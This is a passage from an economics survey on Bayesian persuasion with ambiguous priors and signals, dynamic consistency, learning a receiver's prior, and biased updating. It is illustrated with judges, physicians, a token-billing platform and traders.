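The same caution benefits the prosecutor if conviction has a sure payoff of 0.5, while acquittal has a payoff of 1 for an innocent defendant and 0 for a guilty one. The judge now fears acquitting a guilty defendant, so only her highest prior of guilt matters. The prosecutor can flag two thirds of innocent defendants, which lowers the judge's average payoff to 0.617. Without any evidence, she would have acquitted everyone and averaged 0.7.

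Hedlund, Kauffeldt and Lammert (2021), in *Persuasion under ambiguity*, worked out the general rule for two states and two actions. Their receiver has an interval of priors and scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best expected payoffs:

$$V(a)=\alpha\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]+(1-\alpha)\max_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]$$

A higher $\alpha$ means more pessimism, and $\alpha=1$ is the maxmin rule. What matters is the sensitivity of each action, meaning how much its payoff differs between the two states. If the sender's favourite action is the less sensitive one, he gains from a more pessimistic receiver. If it is the more sensitive one, he loses. Applying their formula to priors from 0.2 to 0.4 gives these results:

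| Judge's payoffs | Innocents flagged if she is fully optimistic | Innocents flagged under maxmin | Default payoff | Maxmin judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts depend on guilt | 40.8% | 40.8% | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| Acquittal pays a sure 0.5 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| Conviction pays a sure 0.5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 0.700 | 0.617 |

When both verdicts are equally sensitive, $\alpha$ has no effect, and an optimist with the same range would convict in the same cases. The original judge's 1.4 points therefore come from the width of her range, not from pessimism. Width helps because of Bayes' rule. If the prosecutor flags 3/7 of the innocent, as he did for the judge with the correct prior, the posteriors from priors of 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.489, which is less than the 0.5 that a prior of 0.3 produces. The judge therefore acquits, and the prosecutor has to flag fewer innocent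 people to get a conviction.

This effect explains why Hedlund and colleagues find that ambiguity-sensitive receivers tend to be harder to persuade. Widening the range around a fixed midpoint never helps the sender if the two actions are equally sensitive, or if the receiver weighs best and worst cases equally. It can help only if the receiver's attitude already favours the sender's preferred action. Even then, if the actions are almost equally sensitive, a sender facing a pessimistic receiver does best with a moderately wide range.

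These calculations assume that the judge must give a definite verdict. If she could decide by tossing a coin, she would be right half the time whether or not the defendant was guilty, so she would convict outright only when her lowest posterior reached one half. The prosecutor would again do best to flag 25% of the innocent, and the judge would be right 82.5% of the time.

### Evidence with an unknown key

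So far the judge has known exactly how the investigation works. In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) give the receiver a single, correct prior but let the sender make the evidence ambiguous. The sender commits to a set of signals, and a third party picks one of them by drawing from an Ellsberg urn whose composition neither side knows. Both sides see the message but not which signal produced it. The receiver updates her prior once for each possible signal and then applies the maxmin rule to the resulting set of posteriors.

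Their main example is a drug company that wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a generic. To match the judge's numbers, suppose the generic is effective with probability 0.7 and gives the physician a payoff of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, while the brand-name drug gives her a certain 0.5 after its cost. By default she prescribes the generic, for an expected payoff of 0.7. With an ordinary signal, the company can get her to prescribe its drug at most 60% of the time, and her expected payoff stays at 0.7.

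Now the company commissions a perfect test of the generic that returns one of two codes, but does not specify which code means "effective". Either code could mean that the generic is ineffective, so prescribing it has a worst-case payoff of 0, and the physician always prescribes the brand-name drug. She gets 0.5 instead of 0.7, although her prior is correct and the test makes no errors.

Beauchêne and colleagues prove that this works whenever the sender's favourite action has the highest worst-case payoff for the receiver. The result includes ties, so it covers the original judge, whose worst-case payoff is 0 for either verdict. The prosecutor doesn't need the tie to be broken in his favour. Suppose the laboratory reports one code for 97.6% of guilty defendants and the other for everyone else, and the judge doesn't know which code is which. Whichever code she sees, the probability of guilt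 is 1 if it is the first code and 0.01 if it is the second. In the worst case, a conviction has a 1% chance of being right and an acquittal has none. If she has to give a definite verdict, she convicts all 1,000 defendants and is right about 300 of them. That 30% accuracy is 40 points below her default.

The prosecutor is exploiting the judge's ambiguity aversion. A Bayesian judge who thought both keys equally likely would be unharmed, because she would consider each code equally likely for guilty and innocent defendants, learn nothing from it, and acquit everyone.

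Statisticians call this widening of beliefs dilation. Beauchêne and colleagues illustrate it with a coin. Someone tosses it fairly, then either tosses it again or turns it over, but the observer doesn't know how this second step is done. Before the first toss, the observer gives the second result a 50% chance of being heads. Once the observer learns the first result, whatever it is, that chance could be anything from 0% to 100%.

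Ambiguity can also harm a sender who is himself ambiguity-averse, but he can hedge against it. In another of their examples, the physician chooses between a generic, an old brand-name drug and a new one, which are worth −1, 0 and 1 to the company. The new drug is equally likely to be good or bad. She prescribes it if her probability that it is good is at least 3/4, the generic if that probability is below 1/4, and the old drug otherwise. An ordinary signal earns the company at most 1/2, which it achieves by producing posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often.

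A signal with posteriors of 0 and 3/4 would produce the higher one two thirds of the time, but the lower one would lead the physician to prescribe the generic. The company can prevent this by making it unclear whether it is using this signal or the ordinary one. After bad news her posterior is then either 0 or 1/4, and she stays with the old drug because the generic's worst-case payoff is no higher. The company's payoff would be 2/3 if its preferred signal is in use and 1/2 if the ordinary one is. To hedge, it duplicates every message, so that one set of copies follows the preferred signal and the other follows the ordinary one, and the physician doesn't know which set is which. Under either assignment, the preferred signal produces nearly all the messages, and the company's guaranteed payoff comes as close to 2/3 as it likes. Beauchêne and colleagues call such duplicates synonyms. The physician's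 average payoff is the same as it would be by default, so ambiguous evidence doesn't always harm the receiver.

A judge who foresaw that she would convict everyone would refuse to read the laboratory's report. Beauchêne and colleagues show that a sender can often get around such a refusal. If he gains from ambiguity and the receiver gains from his best ordinary signal, he can mix a little ambiguity into that signal so that both still benefit. This doesn't work for the prosecutor, because his best ordinary signal gives the judge no gain to offset the harm from the ambiguity.

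### Deciding before the report arrives

The judge who convicts everyone is acting against a plan she would have preferred before she saw the code. At that point, a plan to convict whatever the code turns out to be is right 30% of the time under either key, and a plan to acquit is right 70% of the time. She therefore prefers to acquit, even though she already knows that reading either code will change her mind.

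Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, argues that Beauchêne and colleagues' results depend on this reversal. A dynamically consistent agent plans an action for each possible message before it arrives, and still wants to follow the plan afterwards. In Cheng's example, a politician wants a voter to choose the status quo over a new policy that he prefers by default. With an ordinary signal, he chooses the status quo three quarters of the time. With an unknown key, he chooses it every time if he decides after seeing the message, but not if he decides beforehand, because he then judges that he would do better to ignore the message.

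Cheng proves that if both sides use the maxmin rule and the receiver is dynamically consistent, the sender can't gain anything from ambiguity. The receiver's plan $f$ solves

$$\max_f\min_{\pi\in\Pi}U_R(\pi,f)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible signals. By the minimax theorem, which allows the order of the maximum and minimum to be swapped, the plan she chooses must also be a best response to some single signal $\pi^*$ in the set. The sender's worst-case payoff over the whole set can't exceed his payoff under $\pi^*$. He could therefore have committed to $\pi^*$ openly, and she would have followed the same plan.

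A judge who plans ahead can plan to ignore every message. If she has one correct prior, that plan gives her the default payoff under every key. The plan she picks has a worst case at least as good, so ambiguous evidence can't lower her payoff below the default.

Cheng stated in a later version of the paper that the theorem also covers a receiver with a range of priors, but Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, found that the argument does not carry over directly. The receiver's plan is still a best response to some joint distribution of states and messages. However, that distribution may combine one prior with one signal and another prior with another signal, and there may be no single signal that produces the same distribution. Cheng shows that ambiguity still gains the sender nothing when there are two states and two actions, as in the judge's case, but leaves larger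 problems open.

Planning ahead doesn't protect the judge from her own range of priors, though. With ordinary evidence, the prosecutor flags every guilty defendant and a share $x$ of innocent ones, and the judge's priors run from 0.2 to 0.4. If guilt has frequency $p$, the plan "convict if flagged" is right with probability $1-(1-p)x$, which is $1-0.8x$ in the worst case. "Acquit everyone" is right 60% of the time in the worst case. If she has to choose between definite verdicts, she accepts any $x$ up to 0.5, so the prosecutor flags half the innocent. At a true frequency of 0.3, she is then right 65% of the time, compared with 70% if she acquitted everyone, which is her default, and 71.4% if she had waited for the flag before deciding. Planning ahead guarantees that her worst-case payoff over her priors is no lower than her default's, but her payoff at the true frequency can be lower.

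Dynamic consistency is also demanding. After reading a code, the judge knows that the defendant is either certainly guilty or 99% likely to be innocent. She has to acquit, even though convicting now has the better worst case, because she would also have convicted after the other code, which she now knows didn't arrive. Many decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what is still possible, a principle called consequentialism. According to *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), an ambiguity-averse agent must violate either this principle or dynamic consistency, at least if its preferences extend to all possible choices.

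Cheng describes three situations in which the planning view is reasonable. The receiver may have to sign a contract that fixes her action for each outcome, as with an insurance policy. She may use one of the updating rules that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff designed to keep an agent to its earlier plan. Or she may foresee that she would reverse her plan and commit to it in advance, for example by programming an algorithm to decide. A judge could similarly write down, before she opens the report, which result would lead her to convict.

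### When ambiguity helps both sides

Cheng's theorem assumes that the sender considers only his own worst case. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and use the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, with a dynamically consistent receiver. They find that ambiguity can still benefit the sender, but only if the receiver has at least three actions.

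In their example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, and an investor responds to the result. The banks are equally likely to be in good or bad health. The investor can choose a defensive, growth or speculative investment. Each cell below gives the regulator's payoff, then the investor's.

| Banks' health | Defensive | Growth | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
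| Good | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator would like to reveal the banks' health, but an investor who knew it was bad would speculate. Her best ordinary test recommends "defensive" whenever the banks' health is bad and a quarter of the time when it is good. After that recommendation, the investor thinks there is a one in five chance that their health is good, which is just enough to stop him speculating. Both average 1.25.

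This test is equivalent to running a fully revealing test with probability 3/4 and an uninformative one, which always recommends "defensive", with probability 1/4. If the investor follows the recommendations, both sides average 1.5 under the revealing test and 0.5 under the uninformative one. Suppose the regulator leaves it ambiguous which test is in use. An ambiguity-averse investor behaves as if the worse test were more likely than he thinks. If $\mu_\theta$ is the weight he gives to test $\theta$ and $u_\theta$ is his expected payoff under it, the weights that guide his behaviour are

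$$w_\theta=\frac{\mu_\theta\,\varphi'(u_\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_{\theta'}\,\varphi'(u_{\theta'})}$$

When $\varphi(u)=\sqrt{u+4}$ and both sides give the revealing test a weight of 0.768, the investor acts as if the weight were 0.75, so he still follows the recommendations. The revealing test runs more often than an openly announced mixture would allow, and the average payoff of both sides rises from 1.25 to about 1.268.

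The gain depends on both sides preferring the same test. If the investor preferred the uninformative one, his caution would shift weight towards the revealing test and he would start to speculate. Cheng and colleagues show that a sender can gain from ambiguity only by including at least one pair of signals that both sides rank the same way. They also show why the sender can't gain this way when the receiver has only two options. A receiver who doesn't choose the better option after each message is either ignoring the messages or doing the opposite of what they suggest, so better information can't improve his payoff unless he responds to it in full. A prosecutor therefore can't gain from ambiguous evidence when the judge is dynamically consistent, has a single prior and can only convict or acquit.

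### How people respond to ambiguous messages

The prosecutor achieves a 100% conviction rate only if the judge updates each reading separately and then hedges between them. Kellner and colleagues tested whether people do this, in an experiment with 119 participants in Mannheim and Düsseldorf. A computer drew a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and sent a message about it. The participant then guessed the number and earned less the further the guess was from it.

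If the number was below 50, the computer sent an unambiguous message to that effect. A known threshold $c$, which was 54, 64, 86 or 96, divided the range from 50 to 100. For numbers in this range, the computer sent either a cross or a hash. A hidden draw from an urn of red and blue balls decided which symbol meant below $c$ and which meant above. Some participants knew that half the balls were red, and others knew nothing about the mix. Each participant made nine guesses.

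Someone who thinks the two colours equally likely learns only that the number is at least 50 and should guess 75, whatever the threshold. A maxmin participant who considers every urn possible should choose the guess that has the same average error whether the number lies between 50 and the threshold or above it. With a threshold of 96, this guess is 83.9, which misses by 14.1 on average in either case. A guess of 75 would miss by an average of 11.6 in the first case and 23 in the second. For thresholds of 54, 64 and 86, the maxmin guesses are 66.1, 70 and 80.

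Kellner and colleagues based their main results on the 47.9% of participants who usually gave the exact Bayesian answer when a message was unambiguous. They also controlled for anchoring, the tendency to guess closer to any number one is shown, which they measured in separate tasks where the threshold carried no information. Among ambiguity-averse participants facing the unknown urn, each extra point on the threshold raised the guess by 0.126 points, with a standard error of 0.061. Under the maxmin rule, the increase would be between 0.35 and 0.42 points. For ambiguity-neutral participants with the same urn, the estimated increase was 0.015 points.

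People therefore moved in the predicted direction, by about a third of the predicted amount. The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the estimate for ambiguity-neutral participants is based on only 30 guesses. Its standard error is 0.248, so it doesn't rule out a response as large as the maxmin one. Ambiguity-averse participants who knew the urn held equal numbers of each colour responded almost as much, at 0.096, although this estimate was not significantly different from zero. Participants who were worse at Bayesian updating also followed the threshold, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

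Kellner and colleagues suggest that some participants may have perceived less ambiguity than the theory assumes, and that others may have been dynamically consistent, since even a maxmin participant would prefer, before seeing the symbol, to guess 75 after either one. Evidence from other experiments is mixed on how common such consistency is. Kellner and colleagues cite two in which people's updating fitted consequentialism better than dynamic consistency, while Cheng reads an experiment by Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva as evidence that many people update consistently. In that experiment, people were willing to pay as much for a bet when they would first receive a message that widened their beliefs as when they would not, whereas a maxmin agent who updates each reading separately would have paid less with the message.

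## A platform that learns its user's prior

The prosecutor could exploit the judge's error only because he knew her prior. Keeping a prior secret may not protect an agent, however, because a counterparty who deals with the same agent repeatedly can work out the prior from the agent's choices, as Li and Lin (2025) show in *Learning to Design Information*.

The paper's main example is a platform that charges by the token for access to a language model. A user submits a request, and the platform privately assesses whether the model will succeed. It either recommends going ahead or says it can't help. The platform earns money whenever the user proceeds, even if the output is useless.

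The payoffs in this example come from one of their proofs. The user gains 1 by proceeding with a request that works, loses 1 by proceeding with one that fails, and gets 0 by stopping. Suppose one request in eight would work and the platform can tell which, but the user believes that three in ten would. The platform recommends every workable request and an announced share $x$ of the others. Like the judge, the user follows a recommendation as long as $x$ is at most his prior odds of success, $r=3/7$.

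A platform that knew the user's prior would set $x=3/7$. Over 1,000 requests, it would make 125 recommendations that work and 375 that don't. The user would expect to break even but would lose 250, so his harm is 0.25 per request.

### Finding the switching point

A platform that doesn't know $r$ can find it by binary search. It tries $x=0.5$, and the user refuses, so $r$ is below 0.5. He then accepts 0.25 and 0.375, refuses 0.4375, and accepts 0.406. After these five answers, the platform knows that his prior is between 28.9% and 30.4%. Each further answer halves the range of possible odds.

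With more than two states, the platform uses a message that it sends in only two of them, so the user's response reveals the ratio of those two prior probabilities. It repeats this for other pairs and combines the ratios to recover the whole prior. Li and Lin assume that the platform knows the user's payoffs, the true frequencies of the states and a lower bound on the probability the user gives each state.

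They measure the platform's loss from having to learn the prior by its regret, which is the total payoff it would have earned over $T$ requests had it known the prior from the start, minus what it actually earned. Li and Lin (2025), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, had already solved a simpler version, in which a new user with the correct prior arrives each time. In that version, the lowest achievable regret is of order $\log T$, or $\log\log T$ when users have only two actions. Estimating the prior by counting how often each state occurs would lead to regret of at least order $\sqrt T$.

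### Why the platform waits

A user who returns has a reason to mislead the platform. If he refused every offer with $x$ above 0.1, the platform would conclude that he was a sceptic and settle on $x=0.1$. He would then expect to earn $0.3-0.7\times0.1=0.23$ per request instead of 0. His payoff at the true frequency would also rise, from −0.25 to 0.0375.

Li and Lin's platform counters this by delaying its response. It records what the user does the first time the test message appears, keeps the same rule for a fixed number of further requests while ignoring his choices, and only then updates. If it used those later choices, one made near the end of the wait would affect the next rule almost at once.

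Suppose the user has a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, meaning that he values each request 10% less than the one before. When $x=0.25$, refusing a recommendation lowers his expected payoff by 0.26. If one refusal got him the better rule from the next request onwards, it would be worth $0.23\times0.9/0.1\approx2.1$ to him, so he would refuse. If the better rule started only after 50 more requests, it would be worth about 0.011, so he would accept. He might still mislead the platform when $x$ is within about 0.009 of his true odds, where refusing barely lowers his payoff, but the platform's estimate would then be off by no more than about 0.009.

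If the platform used its estimate without adjustment, even a small error could lose it every sale. At $x=0.43$, just above the user's odds of 0.4286, he would refuse every recommendation and sales would drop from 50% of requests to zero. Lowering $x$ to 0.41 would keep sales at 48.4%. Li and Lin call this adjustment robustification. In general, the platform makes each recommendation slightly more convincing than its estimate requires, and occasionally reveals the state to keep the average posterior equal to the prior.

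To get its estimate accurate to about $1/T$, the platform needs a number of tests proportional to $\log T$. The wait after each test must also grow with $\log T$, and it must be longer for a more patient user. Together these give

$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(\frac{\log^2 T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The average loss per request therefore shrinks towards zero, and secrecy protects the user only for a while.

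This result assumes that the user's prior never changes. Li and Lin treat the prior as the end point of earlier learning with a misspecified model, and leave open what happens if the user keeps learning. The assumption is strong in the token example, where the user expects half the requests he pays for to work but only a quarter do. A couple of dozen invoices might be enough to make him suspicious.

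### Patience as a defence

The user's impatience is essential to the result. To show this, Li and Lin compare the user to a buyer with a private valuation. Let $g$ be the chance that he proceeds with a workable request and $b$ the chance that he proceeds with an unworkable one. His expected payoff is

$$\frac{r\,g-b}{1+r}$$

This has the same form as the payoff of a buyer who values an item at $r$, receives it with probability $g$ and pays $b$. A seller who knew $r$ would charge exactly that, but one who doesn't has to offer several options and let each buyer choose the one he likes best.

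Any learning algorithm, however complicated, gives each type of user some average $g$ and $b$ over the whole run. A fully patient user cares only about these averages, and can get another type's averages by imitating that type from start to finish. So the algorithm can do no better than a menu of one-off deals. Li and Lin prove that when one request in eight is workable, every menu leaves the platform with regret of at least 1/16 per request against some user with odds between 3/8 and 1. Regret against a fully patient user therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

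For an impatient user, the lower bound is 1/16 of the effective horizon $\sum_t\gamma^t$. Over a long run, that comes to about half a sale when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 62 sales when $\gamma=0.999$. The user benefits only if he is willing to turn down offers he thinks are good. A stream of one-time users with the same prior can't defend itself this way, because the person who refuses an offer never sees the better terms.

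The user's patience can also help the platform once it knows the prior. In another of Li and Lin's examples, the user earns 1 for matching his action to one of three states, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The platform earns 1, ½ or 0, depending only on the action. If it treats each period separately, it averages 0.7 and the user averages 0.5, the same as he would get with no information. With two periods and a fully patient user, the platform can always recommend its favourite action in the first period and promise him good information in the second if he complies. The user gets 0.2 and then 0.8, so he still averages 0.5, but the platform's average rises to 0.775. Such promises don't help the platform in the token example, where the user can only proceed or stop.

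### A user who underreacts

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, consider a receiver whose prior is correct and known but who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. If the prior is $\mu_0$ and the Bayesian posterior is $\nu$, the receiver acts on

$$\hat\nu=(1-\alpha)\mu_0+\alpha\nu$$

where $\alpha$ is the receiver's responsiveness, which the sender doesn't know. Their running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Suppose 25% of orders are fraudulent, and a merchant asks for extra verification only if she believes the chance of fraud is at least 0.6. The marketplace always wants verification. A Bayesian merchant would need a posterior of 0.6, but one with $\alpha=0.7$ needs

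$$\nu=0.25+\frac{0.6-0.25}{0.7}=0.75$$

Posteriors must average to 0.25, so the marketplace can produce a posterior of 0.75 for at most a third of orders, or 0.6 for at most 42%. If $\alpha$ were below 0.47, even conclusive proof of fraud wouldn't change her decision.

Binary search would find $\alpha$ with regret of order $\log T$, but Pan and colleagues do better by using the fact that errors in the two directions have unequal effects. If a warning is stronger than necessary, it still works and the marketplace misses only a few verifications, whereas a warning that is too weak achieves nothing. Their algorithm therefore starts with strong warnings and weakens them in steps until one fails. It then returns to the last level that worked and squares the step size.

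In this case, the marketplace starts by designing its warnings for a responsiveness of 0.47. Steps of 1/2 and 1/4 fail immediately. Steps of 1/16 succeed three times before one fails, and steps of 1/256 succeed eleven times. By then the marketplace knows that $\alpha$ lies between 0.697 and 0.701. Six such rounds are enough for a million orders. Each round has at most one failure, and the losses from its successful tests total at most a constant, so regret is of order $\log\log T$. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a lower order.

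They also prove that persuasion can't push this merchant below her default payoff. The advantage of verifying over not verifying is linear in the probability of fraud. It is negative at her prior and at least zero at the belief she acts on. The correct posterior is further from her prior in the same direction, so the advantage there is at least as large. If she gains 0.4 by verifying a fraudulent order and loses 0.6 by verifying an honest one, she averages 0.05 per order, while a Bayesian merchant would get 0.

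This merchant benefits when the marketplace learns how she updates. If it assumed she was Bayesian, its warnings would raise her belief only to 0.495, and she would ignore them and lose the 0.05.

But the guarantee depends on a correct prior. If the token user, who thinks 30% of requests are workable, had a responsiveness of 0.7, the platform would have to lower $x$ from 0.429 to 0.303. His harm would fall from 0.25 to 0.14 per request, but it wouldn't disappear. (Underreaction can have different consequences when the counterparty offers bets, as it does to the trader with a wrong prior.)

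### A platform with only one chance

A sender who meets the receiver only once can't experiment to learn the prior. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a sender who considers a set of possible priors and chooses the signal that does best in the worst case. With two states, the worst case is the receiver who is hardest to persuade, so the sender designs the signal for the lowest prior in the set. If the token platform thought the user's prior could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, it would set $x=1/9$ and sell 22.2% of requests instead of 50%. The user with a prior of 0.3 would gain 0.028 per request instead of losing 0.25.

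Other people's past choices can narrow the set of possible priors. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal 2025), a new prosecutor knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors got as many convictions as they could, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20% of defendants were guilty. If they wanted acquittals, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, so the figure is 70%. A cautious prosecutor assumes 20% and flags a quarter of the innocent as guilty. If the judge's prior is 30% and correct, she is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 70% if the prosecutor had known her prior.

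Kosterina shows that when there are more than two states, both sides can be worse off if the platform knows less about the user's prior. A version of her model illustrates this with three kinds of request, worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user, where proceeding costs 1.6. The user thinks their frequencies are 20%, 40% and 40%, while the platform thinks they are 80%, 12% and 8%. The platform knows only a minimum for each of the user's probabilities. It always recommends requests worth 2, and each side calculates its payoff from its own beliefs.

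| Known minimums for the user's prior | Share of requests worth 0 it recommends | Share of requests worth 1 it recommends | Platform's expected sales | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 40% | 25% | 0% | 28% | 0.08 |
| 16.7%, 16.7%, 33.3% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 22% | 0.04 |

The less informed platform has to allow for a user who thinks half of all requests are worthless, so it recommends fewer worthless requests. It partly makes up for the lost sales by recommending some of the requests worth 1, which is still less than the price of 1.6. This user thinks requests worth 1 are common, so the change leaves him worse off.

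The harm arises only when a platform with partial knowledge comes to know less. Kosterina finds that the receiver always prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows the prior exactly, and does best when the sender is completely ignorant. Such a sender must be so cautious that it recommends only what the receiver would choose with full information. She suggests that courts could withhold the judge's identity from prosecutors until they have collected their evidence.

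### Whether a maxmin user is harder to learn

A maxmin user choosing between two actions still has a single switching point. In the token example, stopping is safe, so only his lowest prior matters, as with the judge whose acquittals were safe. If his priors run from 0.2 to 0.4, he switches at $x=0.25$, exactly as a Bayesian with a prior of 0.2 would. The platform could find that point just as quickly by binary search, without knowing why he switches there. Pan and colleagues observe something similar for a receiver whose prior and responsiveness are both unknown. With two states and two actions, regret is still of order $\log\log T$, because only the switching point matters.

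The platform would need a second search to predict his behaviour in other choices. With payoffs like the original judge's, he would switch at 0.408, the geometric mean of his lowest and highest odds. From the two switching points, the platform could calculate his highest odds, $0.408^2/0.25\approx 2/3$, and so his highest prior, 0.4. The second search roughly doubles the number of tests but doesn't change how regret grows with $T$.

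The maxmin user's advantage is that he may have less to lose once the platform has learned his switching point. These are the results when one request in eight is workable:

| User | Unworkable requests recommended | Requests he proceeds with | Harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior 0.125 (correct) | 14.3% | 25.0% | 0 |
| Bayesian, prior 0.3 | 42.9% | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| Prior 0.3, responsiveness 0.7 | 30.3% | 39.0% | 0.140 |
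| Maxmin, priors 0.2 to 0.4 | 25.0% | 34.4% | 0.094 |
| Maxmin, priors 0.1 to 0.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% | −0.028 |

The platform still harms the user whose priors run from 0.2 to 0.4, because his range excludes the true frequency. A user whose range includes the true frequency has the same protection as a judge with a safe acquittal, even if the platform knows his exact range.

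## A trader with a wrong prior

The token platform chose which requests to recommend, but it didn't control how much the user lost when a request failed. A counterparty who offers bets also sets the stakes. In von Beringe and Whitmeyer's model, a hostile principal does this without seeing the agent's private message. The agent can take one of his bets or refuse them all for a sure payoff of 0, and he wants to minimize her average payoff under the true probabilities. The bookie in a Dutch book argument is more powerful because he also sees the news and offers bets both before and after it.

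Suppose a company is equally likely to hit or miss its sales target, but a trader puts the chance of a hit at 0.6. She reads a private report that is right 70% of the time. The principal offers her a bet that pays her 1 if the company hits the target and costs her 3 if it misses. After a favourable report, her probability of a hit is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.7}{0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3}\approx0.778$$

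After a favourable report, the trader's probability of winning is 0.778. She expects to gain $0.778-3\times0.222=0.111$, so she accepts the offer. The correct probability is 0.7, so she loses $3\times0.3-0.7=0.2$ on average. After an unfavourable report, her probability is 0.391 and she refuses. Half the reports are favourable, so she loses an average of 0.1 per offer.

The principal can offer this bet without knowing whether the trader's prior is 0.5 or 0.6. If she has the correct prior of 0.5, she will refuse the bet after either report, so he loses nothing by offering it. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove a general version of this for a principal who is uncertain how the agent updates. Keeping her prior secret therefore doesn't protect the trader, though secrecy could at least delay the token platform.

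### Overreaction and underreaction

The loss comes from the gap between 0.7 and 0.778. Write $x$ for a probability of a hit. The bet's expected payoff is

$$f(x)=x-3(1-x)=4x-3$$

which is negative below 0.75 and positive above it. The correct posteriors are 0.3 and 0.7, so nobody with correct beliefs would ever take the bet. The trader takes it because her posterior is on the other side of 0.75.

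With more states, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes the convex hull of the correct posteriors, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. If one of the agent's posteriors lies outside the hull, a flat surface separates it from the hull. Every linear function of beliefs is the expected payoff of some bet, so the principal can use this surface to construct a bet with a positive expected payoff at the agent's posterior and a negative one at every correct posterior. Since raising the stakes doesn't change her choice, her loss has no limit in units of utility. If the stakes were in money, her risk aversion and wealth would limit them.

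Von Beringe and Whitmeyer say that an agent overreacts to a message if the correct posterior lies between her prior and her own posterior. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why a wrong prior always causes this when there are two states and two messages. The trader's prior odds of a hit are 1.5 instead of 1. Each report multiplies her odds by the correct factor, so her posterior odds are also 1.5 times the correct odds. They are 3.5 instead of 2.33 after a favourable report, and 0.64 instead of 0.43 after an unfavourable one. A prior that is too high raises every posterior, so the highest one ends up above the range of the correct posteriors. A prior that is too low puts the lowest one below that range. The exception is a message that proves the state, because no prior can push a posterior probability above 1.

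An agent underreacts if each of her posteriors lies between the correct prior and the correct posterior. No menu of bets can give such an agent a negative average payoff. For a single bet, let $f$ be the expected payoff from accepting, as a function of belief. She can lose on average only if she accepts after some message when she should refuse, so that $f$ is negative at the correct posterior but not at hers. Her posterior lies between the correct one and the prior, and $f$ is linear, so $f$ can't be negative at the prior either. If she accepted after every message, her average payoff would equal $f$ at the prior, because the correct posteriors average to the prior. If she refuses after some other message, $f$ is negative at her posterior and therefore at the correct one too, so refusing only raises her average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the result to longer menus by adding one bet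 at a time.

For example, suppose the trader has the correct prior but moves only to 0.6 or 0.4 after a report. She accepts a bet that pays 1 on a hit and costs 0.6 on a miss after either report. Accepting after an unfavourable report is a mistake that costs her 0.12 on average, but accepting after a favourable one earns her 0.52, so she gains 0.2 per offer on average.

With two messages, underreaction is the only safe way to deviate from the correct posteriors. If the trader's prior were above 0.7, an unfavourable report would leave her posterior probability of a hit on the wrong side of 0.5, above it, so she would no longer be underreacting to that report either.

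Some errors lose the agent money even though her posteriors never leave the interval. In Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model of confirmation bias, an agent sometimes misreads a message that contradicts her prior as one that supports it. Suppose a trader with the correct posteriors occasionally mistakes an unfavourable report for a favourable one. The principal offers her a bet that wins 3 on a hit and loses 7 on a miss. The bet breaks even when the probability of a hit is 0.7, as it is after a favourable report, but she loses 4 on average when she has misread an unfavourable one.

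Experiments that state the prior and the signal explicitly tend to find underreaction, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that one reason is that underreaction is safe. Their theorem proves that it is safe, but not that this is why people underreact. They also note that professional forecasters, households and investors tend to overreact to news in surveys.

### A trader with a range of priors

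If the trader considers every prior from 0.4 to 0.6, her posteriors after a favourable report run from 0.609 to 0.778. The bet's lowest expected payoff is $4\times0.609-3=-0.565$, so she refuses it under the maxmin rule.

She is just as safe from any other bet, for the same reason as the judge with a safe acquittal. Let $C$ be her set of priors, $p_0$ the true prior and $b$ the payoff of a bet that she prefers to a sure zero after message $s$. If $p_0$ is in $C$, then

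$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[b\mid s]\;\ge\;\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_{p}[b\mid s]\;\ge\;0$$

This is true after every message, so her average payoff can't be negative. The argument holds for any stakes and any number of bets on the menu, even if the principal can read her report. She is fully protected, but only if three conditions are met.

The trader's set of priors must contain the true prior to protect her from expected losses. If the set runs from 0.55 to 0.65, her lowest posterior after a favourable report is 0.740. She then refuses to risk 3 to win 1 but agrees to risk 2.8 to win 1, and loses 0.07 per offer on average.

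She must also know how accurate the report is. If she thinks it is right 90% of the time, even a prior of 0.4 gives a posterior of 0.857, so she accepts the original bet and loses the same 0.1 as the Bayesian. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) studies an agent who doubts a signal's stated accuracy and may follow her own view of it. Such an agent can overreact, or even become less confident in a state when the stated accuracy implies she should become more confident. The trader could protect herself by considering a range of accuracies as well as a range of priors, but she would then refuse more good bets.

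Finally, refusing must leave her with a sure payoff. The judge whose priors ran from 0.3 to 0.5 had no such option, so including the true prior didn't protect her. Traders often lack one too. Suppose the maxmin trader, before reading any report, owns an asset that pays 4 on a hit and nothing on a miss. Its worst-case expected value is 1.6, so she will sell it for 1.7, although its true expected value is 2. Her caution therefore loses her 0.3 in expectation.

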